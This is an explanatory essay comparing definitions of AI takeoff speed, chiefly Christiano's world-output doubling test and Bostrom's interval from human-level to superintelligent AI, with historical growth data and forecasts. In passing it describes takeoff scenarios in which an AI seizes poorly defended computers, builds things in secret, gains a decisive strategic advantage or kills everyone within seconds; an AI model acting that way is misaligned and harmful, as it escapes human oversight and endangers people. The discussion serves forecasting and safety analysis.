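# Two definitions of AI takeoff speed: world-output doublings and the time from human-level to superhuman AI

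## What takeoff means and where the two definitions came from

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. People who expect this transition disagree about how fast it will happen, and they have measured its speed in two main ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

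Suppose that in January an AI system matches human professionals at practically all cognitive work, and that by September its successors are far better at it than any human. World output grows by 3% that year, about its usual rate, because factories, hospitals and regulators have had no time to change. On Bostrom's measure, takeoff took eight months. He would call this "moderate", since he reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days. On Christiano's measure, the speed of takeoff can't be determined yet, because output has not doubled over four years or over one, and the answer depends on later growth. Some forecasters take a future of roughly this kind seriously. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the jump in ability as taking months, in a world that otherwise looks similar to today's, and says that few people still find an overnight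 jump plausible.

World output, also called gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. At 3% growth a year, it doubles in about 23 years. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the present doubling time as roughly 25 years. At 30% growth, it would double in under three years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and many writers use "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at practically all of those tasks. Authors set these two thresholds differently, which can change how long takeoff appears to last. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

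Takeoff speed matters to people who worry about alignment mainly because it affects how much warning and practice they get. In a gradual takeoff, Alexander argues, everyone can see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate. Developers can test systems slightly below human ability, governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. In a sudden takeoff, researchers must have their alignment methods ready beforehand, without trial and error on the systems that matter. Alexander does see one advantage in a sudden takeoff, because whoever builds the first such AI controls the process alone and could act well without lobbying anyone, whereas a gradual takeoff leaves the outcome to the usual messy political and economic competition. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that takeoff will be sudden, but he grants in *Foom Justifies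 AI Risk Efforts Now* that if one small system might soon outgrow the rest of the world, people outside the field would have more reason to worry about control today.

### Growth modes and runaway systems

Hanson also introduced the economic way of measuring takeoff. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* used a simple growth model in which computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage over humans is strongest, and eventually do most jobs. He concluded that output could come to double in months. A decade later, he put that result in a longer history in his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics of the Singularity* (2008).

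The history is a series of eras, each with its own steady doubling time. The human population, which Hanson uses as a stand-in for output, doubled about every 250,000 years during some two million years of hunting and gathering. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut it to about 15. Each transition took much less time than one doubling had taken in the previous era. Hanson says another speedup of the same proportions, between 60-fold and 250-fold, would make output double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead, which is still far shorter than any doubling time in the economic record. He adds that if the next transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend. Two past transitions are weak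 evidence for a third, and Hanson calls the older figures speculative.

Hanson thought AI could do this because human time and attention are the scarcest input in the economy. Wages alone take about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Firms could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and train human ones, the cost of those workers would fall with the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more resources into better computers. Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, computer models of individual scanned human brains. But he wrote that the forecast does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence improves. Machines that merely match people at most important mental tasks would be enough, so from early on the economic account of takeoff did not require superintelligence.

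Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, focused on how an AI could improve itself. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he pointed out that people improve their technology with brains that stay the same, while an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking also gets better at rewriting them. He compared this to reinvesting the returns from a bond. With a constant investment, the total return y grows linearly with time t, so y = mt for some constant m. If the investor buys more bonds with the returns, y grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, and so rises exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a process with many such feedback loops either to peter out or to "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise in ability, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

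One commenter under the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast from slow takeoff. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's case rests more on a looser argument he made in the same discussion. He argued that humans would find only a narrow range of the possible speeds comfortable, and that nothing steers a self-improving system into that range. He also expected sudden windfalls, such as an AI taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, and he declined to quantify the trajectory.

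Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a shared blog in late 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson focused largely on whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a company, UberTool, that privately improves its own tools, uses each to improve the next, and emerges able to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had tried to build computer tools that would improve one another and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the analogy failed because the human tool-builders could not rebuild themselves.

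Near the end of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also turned out to be using different units, an early form of the later split between output and capability. Hanson summed up the scenario he rejected as a single AI growing in about a week from unimportant to able to take over the world, and he put the growth at over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson explained that he was counting total capacity to do things, "something like economic product".

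Yudkowsky's argument did not need extreme speed. A foom lasting two years, he wrote, would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. At that point they disagreed about secrecy and whether one project could pull away, and duration mattered because it affected both. An economy that doubles every few months is fast by everyday standards, so it would be a mistake to call Hanson's scenario "slow" without qualification, as Matthew Barnett observes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing definitions.

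Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dropped much of the debate's vocabulary but kept Yudkowsky's focus on a machine whose intelligence climbs from human level to far above it. Bostrom also sorted the possible transitions by how long they would take, in bands running from centuries down to minutes, as *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, explains. The forum LessWrong, where much of the later argument took place, follows him. Its entry *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as the passage from a threshold such as human level to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilization. A reader who starts from that definition has adopted the capability view before considering speed.

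Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* returned to Hanson's approach of measuring takeoff by economic growth. Alexander describes Christiano as having inherited the "gradualist torch", partly because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation and Hanson's route looked less likely. Hanson cared most about how fast the economy would double once it had entered the new era, whereas Christiano's test concerns how it gets there, particularly whether it passes through a period of fast but not yet explosive growth. By Christiano's test, an economy that ends up doubling every month could have had a slow or fast takeoff, depending on the years before. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

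### Three meanings of "slow"

Because both lines of thought use the same adjectives, "slow takeoff" can mean at least three things. Some people take it to mean that AI will arrive late, which is a claim about timelines, the calendar dates by which AI reaches its milestones. Others take it to mean that takeoff will last a long time once it begins, and still others that the path will be continuous, staying close to what past trends would predict. These claims are independent. Takeoff might begin in 2060 and end within a week, or begin next year and last two decades. The essay title *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* would contradict itself if "slow" meant late.

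Continuity is the least intuitive of these ideas and the most carefully defined. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. It measures the size of the jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to cover the same ground. By this standard, computer chess jumped a bit over five years in 2007. The definition doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts, because a trend can be smooth and very steep. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such a trend to the face of Everest, where every spot is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski safely. His example is a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being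 able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

Whether progress counts as "continuous" also depends on which past trend one extrapolates, as Barnett notes. Technological progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. If Hanson is right about growth eras, a jump to monthly doublings in world output would break with the industrial trend but fit the longer pattern.

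In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, objected to the term "slow takeoff" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, but he came to see that people were using the term for a smooth takeoff, which might well reach powerful AI sooner. If progress is smooth, each generation of AI helps build the next throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Arnold held this view only weakly, as an expectation about the average case. Smooth progress brings earlier help from AI, but it brings earlier superintelligence only if the hard final steps are no further off. He worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard",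 instead.

The complaint about misreading is sound, but the new terms don't remove all the confusion. Arnold's explanation of his early assumption equates a longer takeoff with "long timelines", which again confuses how long takeoff lasts with when it happens. "Smooth" is also a poor description of Christiano's test, which specifies calendar periods. Output could accelerate without a jump and still go from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling so quickly that no four-year doubling comes first.

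Barnett had run into the same confusion in conversation. People would argue for a slow or fast takeoff, then describe something he had not expected when he asked what they meant. The main entries on speed in his catalogue track different quantities.

| Definition | What it tracks | What counts as slow, soft or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Whether one system outstrips the world's ability to control it | No single system does |
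| Hanson | How unevenly AI ability grows between projects | No project or small group pulls far ahead |
| Bostrom | Clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence | A long interval |
| Continuous takeoff | Distance from the past trend | Progress roughly on trend |
| Christiano | Order of world-output doublings | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
| Tobias Baumann | Share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems | A gradual rise in that share |

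Baumann, who writes on the long-term risks of AI, chose his measure to avoid thresholds such as "human-level" because he thought AI was likely to surpass people in some domains well before others. He also allowed for measures of time other than ordinary time, such as "economic time", which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing.

Barnett adds a position he calls "no takeoff", the belief that world growth never becomes very high after AI is developed, perhaps never above 30% a year. Someone can hold this belief and still expect superintelligence. In that case, takeoff would still last the eight months from January to September by Bostrom's measure, but the one-year doubling in Christiano's test would never happen.

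## Christiano's test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that there would be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling, and added "etc." to extend the pattern to other lengths. Measured by output, takeoff is slow if the four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, and fast if output doubles within a year without a four-year doubling first.

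Output that grows by a fraction g every year doubles in T years when (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives g = 2^(1/T) − 1. The doubling times that matter here correspond to these steady growth rates:

| Doubling time | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary. The world produced about $180 trillion of goods and services in 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which would add about $34 trillion in the first year, more than the United States produces annually.

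Growth does not have to be steady during the four years, because only the levels of output at the start and the end matter. Four years of 20% growth are enough, as are three years at 30% or two at 50%, provided output doesn't fall in the remaining time. One year at 50% and three at 3% would raise output by only about 64%. So the prediction is roughly that the world will spend two to four years growing at 20% to 50% a year before growth reaches 100% a year.

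The "etc." limits how much shorter each doubling can be than the last. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the economy passes through doublings of eight, four, two and one years, as Christiano predicts. If each takes a tenth as long, a one-year doubling can directly follow a ten-year doubling.

### Why the four years must be over first

The word "complete" is essential to the prediction. If Y(t) is the annual rate of output at time t and the first one-year doubling starts at time s, then Y(s + 1) is at least 2Y(s). If output never falls, Y(s − 3) is no larger than Y(s), so output also at least doubles over the four years from s − 3 to s + 1. The same is true of any other four-year interval that contains the one-year doubling.

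If the four-year interval could include the one-year doubling, every one-year doubling would come with a four-year doubling that had started earlier, and takeoff would be slow by output whatever happened. One early reader of the essay took the sentence that way and thought it was true by definition. The prediction can be false only if the four-year interval must end by time s, before the one-year doubling begins.

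The condition that output never falls also matters. If a war or a pandemic halved world output and the economy then recovered within four years, output would have doubled without any contribution from AI. Anyone applying the criterion to such a case would want to compare output with its previous peak.

Once output has doubled over four years without having doubled in one, takeoff can no longer be fast by output, no matter how much later a one-year doubling occurs. Takeoff can be classified as fast only after a one-year doubling has happened.

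The one-year doubling may never come, either because growth levels off, as in the "no takeoff" position Barnett described, or because civilization ends first. Christiano's wording presupposes a first one-year doubling, so if none occurs, it is clearest to say that the criterion does not classify takeoff as either slow or fast.

People who expect AI to end the world early assign substantial probability to this outcome. One commentator, describing what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, listed what must happen for takeoff to be slow as measured by output. AI able to double the economy must be possible before superintelligence, and somebody must choose to build it. Businesses must then use it across many industries, regulators must let them, and four years must pass before superintelligence arrives. Each step seems plausible, but a slow takeoff by this measure requires more than gradual progress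 in AI research.

### Two invented paths

In both paths below, output starts at 100, growth never slows, and the first one-year doubling runs from year 8 to year 9.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 113 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 127 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 17% | 149 | 3% | 113 |
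| 5 | 23% | 183 | 4% | 117 |
| 6 | 32% | 241 | 6% | 124 |
| 7 | 45% | 350 | 10% | 136 |
| 8 | 65% | 577 | 25% | 171 |
| 9 | 110% | 1,212 | 120% | 375 |

Path A is slow by output. Output rises from 113 in year 2 to 241 in year 6, so a four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts. Path B is fast by output. Its fastest four-year growth before the one-year doubling starts is from year 4 to year 8, when output rises by only about half. Output more than triples between years 5 and 9, but that interval contains the one-year doubling, so it doesn't count.

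When the one-year doubling begins, the economy on path A is already nearly six times as large as in year 0. On path B it is 1.7 times as large, and most of the unusual growth came in the last year.

If output had grown by 3% a year before year 0, path A would also satisfy the companion prediction and path B would fail it. But one prediction can hold while the other fails. Suppose output grows by 9.1% a year for nine years and then doubles in the tenth. An eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling, but no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. Suppose instead that growth jumps from 3% to 19%, stays there for four years, and then reaches 100%. The main prediction now holds narrowly. The companion fails, because the first two-year doubling begins in the last of the 19% years and output has grown by only 95% in the eight years before that. The results in cases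 this close depend more on where Christiano set his thresholds than on what living through them would be like.

### What Christiano wanted the test to capture

Christiano thought he and the people who expected a fast takeoff disagreed mainly about the period before superintelligence. Nearly everyone in the argument expected growth to become explosive eventually, or at least expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. In the fast-takeoff view he disputed, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between, because AI has little effect until the decisive system is built.

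Christiano expected "incredibly powerful" AI to come after AI that was merely very powerful and might produce 50% annual growth rather than 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years rather than months or decades, because a slightly worse AI is easier to build and nearly as useful. That argument is separate from his definition. At 50% a year, output more than doubles in two years, so a two-year gap would be long enough for a four-year doubling to come first, making takeoff slow by the output definition. With a nine-month gap, takeoff could easily be fast.

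Christiano called output a good barometer for the other transformative effects of AI, including large military advantages. If he is right, the most powerful systems will emerge in a world where strange things are already happening and most people have noticed. He contrasted this with a world that looks much like 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A plan that suits one of these worlds may be useless in the other.

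Christiano expected even a slow takeoff to take only a few years from start to finish, and he warned that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared in advance. One reader admitted that until then he had associated "slow takeoff" with the idea that existing institutions would cope.

World output includes everything the world produces, including housing, food and haircuts, so AI's contribution has to be very large before it noticeably changes the total. The evidence that would settle the disagreement therefore comes late. The advantage of using world output is that anyone can look up the figure without having to agree on what counts as human-level intelligence.

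### Precedents and forecasts

The pattern of a 4n-year doubling before an n-year doubling applies to any period, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search for past exceptions. The group used historical figures from Wikipedia, most of which come from a series in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998) that was pieced together from estimates of population and income. For each date, the group calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether output had ever doubled in at most four times as many years before that doubling began.

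AI Impacts found two exceptions. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when agriculture began, it doubled in 6,000 years, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The group had to extrapolate to judge the older case. In De Long's table, output rose from $0.31 billion to $0.37 billion over the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC, and at that pace a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. A May 2020 note on the page warns that the group's spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, but both exceptions can be seen directly in De Long's figures.

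The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern. In De Long's preferred series, output doubled between 1650 and 1800 and again between 1800 and 1850. The first doubling took 150 years, which is within the 200 that the pattern allows. The economy passed through intermediate growth rates between farming and industry, but Hanson's history of growth eras makes the change look abrupt because it compares steady farming growth with steady industrial growth.

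There was also a near miss after 1300, when output doubled within 300 years, though it had not doubled in the preceding 1,200. AI Impacts did not count this because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. The group also noted that output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. Output in 1600 was not quite double its 1100 level.

The underlying data are very thin. De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, and he remarked that agreement among the authorities does not show that they are right. He had data on world income per head only from 1820. He observed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and he used this relationship to estimate incomes before 1820 from population growth. His output figures for years before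 1820 therefore contain almost no information beyond the population estimates.

In the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, for example, population goes from 7 million to 14 million and income per head rises by about 4%. The exception depends on those two round population figures. De Long also mentions one authority, Blaxter, who put the population around 5000 BC about eight times higher than everyone else did. That would be about 40 million people, more than Kremer has for 1600 BC, and the growth spurt would have to be moved to an unknown earlier date.

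De Long's alternative series, which holds income constant before 1500, also shows output doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. Output grows by only about 74% between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so the doubling that starts in 10,000 BC finishes a little after 4000 BC. The series shows neither the fall in output between 1100 and 1300 nor the doubling between 1300 and 1600. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls De Long's income estimates crude but the series plausible overall, and says the group had not analysed it in depth.

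A takeoff that was fast by output would thus probably have precedents, but the most recent is about 5,000 years old and took a millennium. The record since then fits Christiano's pattern, including the one great acceleration for which the data are tolerable. This mildly supports his view, but we can infer little from it about an economy in which the workers might be software.

Forecasters have also leaned slightly towards Christiano. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) had a community forecast of 57% for his prediction in April 2025, with a range of 40% to 65%. The forecast was still 57% in late October 2025, with 222 forecasters. On a 2022 question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling*, 45 forecasters gave the companion prediction a 61% chance.

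WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked the same community whether output would double over any four years before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A takeoff that is slow by output before 2050 requires such a doubling, so by this forecast its chance is at most 43%. The 57% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, the year in which the site plans to resolve Christiano's question. People may be answering that question on the assumption that a one-year doubling will come eventually, or the two groups of forecasters may disagree.

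### What counts as output

The output levels used so far were taken as given, but statisticians have to construct such figures by adding up very different goods at some set of prices. AI may change prices unevenly enough that the choice of method affects measured output.

One reader of *Takeoff Speeds* illustrated the problem with a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket extremely cheap and barely changes the price of the other half. For example, each half might cost $50 at first, and the second half might stay at $50. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the price of the basket falls from $100 to $55, and $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the price falls to just over $50, and $100 buys 2.0 baskets. Measured output would be almost the same in both cases, even though the two technologies would be vastly different.

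The Fisher index, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses, gives a different answer. It takes the geometric mean of growth valued at old prices and growth valued at new prices. Suppose people still spend half their money on the goods that became cheap, and so buy 10 or 10,000 times as many of them.

| Price fall for half the goods | Output growth, fixed basket | Output growth, Fisher index |
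|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 times | 100 times |

If people already have all the translations and legal advice they want, they will not buy 10,000 times as much, and the Fisher index will grow much less. The reader's objection is therefore strongest where people want no more of the cheap goods. It also applies to any forecast that does not specify how to measure output, since output could double by one measure but not by another.

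New kinds of goods raise a similar difficulty. The usual long-run figures value past and present output at recent prices, without adjusting for goods, such as telephones and antibiotics, that people in 1800 could not buy at any price. De Long wrote that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose access to everything invented since 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on such things, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. World output grew about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about 59-fold without it, a difference of two doublings. Between 1800 and 1850, output doubles in the adjusted series but rises by only 45% in the unadjusted one. Much of what AI produces may also be new in kind, so a difference of two doublings might arise within only a few years.

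AI already poses this problem on a smaller scale. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimated the value of US AI production from data centres' electricity use. The researchers converted electricity into hours of chip time, priced those hours at rental rates, and assumed that developers use about half of the computing for training and research and half for serving users. To adjust for quality, they tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price of a given amount of text at constant performance fell by about 97% a year. After adjusting for models' longer answers, they found that the price of AI output fell by about 94% a year.

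On these figures, the US AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. It grew by about 145% that year in money terms and by about 2,600% after adjusting for quality. Quality-adjusted output in 2025 came to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the entire US economy. That figure overstates the benefit people received because it values the abundant AI of 2025 at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey also caution that the link between benchmark scores and economic usefulness is uncertain.

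Very little of this appears in GDP. A law firm that buys AI services uses them up in producing legal advice, so national accounts treat them as an intermediate input and count only the advice. Prices fall almost as fast as quantities rise, and revenue-based measures exclude the many people who use AI for free. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if every quality gain had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which they present as an upper bound. With the 4-point increase, an economy growing at 3% would have grown at 7%, doubling in about ten years, so mismeasurement on that scale couldn't hide a four-year doubling.

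The amount of growth that the statistics miss may not stay on that scale. Better computer chips and free websites raised output through the people who used them, which limited how much the statistics could miss. AI may instead replace human labour. At that point, Korinek and McKelvey argue, the price of AI services might stop falling so quickly, because AI would be competing with human workers and not just with last year's AI. Growth that the accounts had missed could then appear in them abruptly. A transformation that had built up over five or six years might enter the statistics in one or two, so a takeoff that people had experienced as gradual would count as fast under Christiano's test.

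Work that nobody sells is even harder to value. A company might keep its best models to itself and use them only to design better ones. National accounts have counted research and development as investment since the international rules were revised in 2008, but statisticians usually value in-house research at its cost. If an AI did the work of 1,000 scientists for the price of the electricity, the accounts would record little more than the cost of the electricity. An AI that built things in secret, without paying anyone, would add nothing to measured output. In such cases output would be a poor indicator of takeoff, because it would largely leave out the activities that mattered most.

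Yudkowsky took this to an extreme in 2021 in a line-by-line response to Christiano's essay. He wrote that he would gladly argue that no four-year doubling of output will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming and transforming the solar system within a few days counts as that one-year doubling. He expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth in between.

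Under ordinary accounting, what happens in those few days would probably not count as output growth, because statisticians value output at the prices people pay, and in this story no people are left to buy anything. The one-year doubling then never happens, and the criterion can't be used to classify the takeoff as fast or slow. If the transformed matter is counted as output anyway, the takeoff was fast by the output definition. Christiano's prediction is false in both cases, since he said a four-year doubling would come and none does.

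## Time from human-level to superhuman AI as the measure of speed

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to "strong superintelligence", meaning intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. His definition does not depend on prices or sales, so an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days would pose no accounting problem for it. He distinguished a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a slow one lasting decades or centuries. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought fast and moderate takeoffs deserved serious attention.

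He chose these bands because they allow different responses, but most current forecasts fall inside the moderate band. That band runs from two months to nine years, so two forecasters can disagree by a factor of 20 and both expect a moderate takeoff.

Bostrom used a simple equation to think about the length of the interval, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

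Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. At first, human researchers supply most of the effort. Beyond a level that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every month, a human-level machine becomes eight times as intelligent as a person after three months and about 1,000 times as intelligent after ten. Calculating the length of a takeoff from the equation therefore requires a unit of intelligence and a level that marks each end of the interval, and there is no agreed version of either.

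### Objections to the two endpoints

One commenter on Christiano's essay objected to both endpoints of Bostrom's definition and called human-level intelligence a bad concept. The usual reason is that AI's abilities are uneven, which also led Baumann to avoid the term. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, and a system can be far better than people at recalling facts but worse than a new employee at noticing that a project has gone wrong. Such a system is not at human level in any useful sense. It may never be, because by the time it matches people at its weakest skill, it may be vastly superhuman at most others.

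The commenter also pointed out that Bostrom's book uses "superintelligence" sometimes for an intellect that greatly exceeds individual people in virtually every domain, and sometimes for a stronger kind that exceeds humanity as a whole. Getting from the first to the second could take up most of the takeoff. The hypothetical takeoff above lasts three months if superintelligence means eight times a person's intelligence, and ten months if it means 1,000 times.

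The most serious complaint was that the danger may not begin at either threshold. People who worry about self-improving AI want to know when a system can start improving itself, which might happen well before it exceeds humans at everything. Others worry about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on the rest of the world. An AI might exceed every individual human without having such a lead. The commenter preferred thresholds tied to particular abilities, such as matching an average engineer in at least one messy, real-world field.

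The starting point of takeoff can shift by decades depending on what counts as human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes the same question as being about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which sounds like a question about ability. If both medians came true and superintelligence arrived in 2117, takeoff would have lasted 70 years measured from the first milestone, or one year measured from the second.

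People also move the start of the interval when they relax their definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. She observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version in mind. A milder version arrives earlier but doesn't change when superintelligence arrives, so takeoff appears longer. For example, two people might both expect a weak form of AGI in 2027, a full form in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. One could count from the weak form and call this a four-year takeoff, while the other counts from the full form and calls it a one-year takeoff. Cotra also finds it hard to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it could achieve in the world, so she prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology.

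### Has the interval begun?

The AI systems of late 2026 are a good test of whether anyone could tell when human-level AI had arrived. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for one of its own models and about 21% for two other leading models.

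A score of 41.3% is closer to parity than it looks, because two equally skilled professionals doing the same projects would each match or beat the other about half the time, or somewhat more often if many results were equally good. But the score is an average, and a model could match professionals at some kinds of project and fail at others.

About a week later, the research group Epoch AI (2026) published a less favourable comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff tried six recent models on tasks from their own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level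 at analysing a data centre.

Two people could agree about what Claude Fable 5.2 can do but disagree about whether takeoff has begun, because they define human-level AI differently. If human-level means doing half of freelance projects as well as a professional, takeoff should begin soon, if it hasn't already. Someone who requires AI to meet an employer's standard across a whole job would say that takeoff hasn't begun, and might not expect it to for years. The model probably comes closer to the freelance standard because a freelance client has already decided what to ask for, while a researcher often has to work out what is worth finding. It clearly doesn't meet the definition of AGI used here, which is doing practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. But the best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so the dates on which AI passes a weak threshold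 and a strong one could be quite close together.

### Davidson's interval from 20% to 100% of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. This definition doesn't rely on a single human level. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that people do with their brains, so some of a plumber's work counts.

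Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as automated driving might start takeoff, while with a 50% threshold, AI might already have transformed the economy before takeoff began. He values world output at about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which pays for human labour, so AI that automated 20% of that labour could add about $10 trillion a year.

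Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a short takeoff by Bostrom's definition could follow a long one by Davidson's. Davidson thought the larger disagreement was about the time between AI that is below human level but hugely influential and AI at human level.

A share of tasks describes uneven systems better than a single level of intelligence does, but automating some tasks may not mean that the rest will follow soon. In a post about an earlier draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that humans performed in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise reach 20% by exploiting its speed, memory and reliability, and then take decades to reach 100%. Davidson adds that much of the evidence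 for a short interval, such as the modest difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains, depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity and so doesn't account for this possibility.

The words "could readily" make this a measure of capability. AI can readily automate a task if organisations could profitably do the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. They need not actually do it, so takeoff by Davidson's measure would go ahead even if every firm refused to use AI. He considered instead measuring the time for economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year, but recognised that AI's abilities might improve very rapidly while bottlenecks delayed the effect on GDP.

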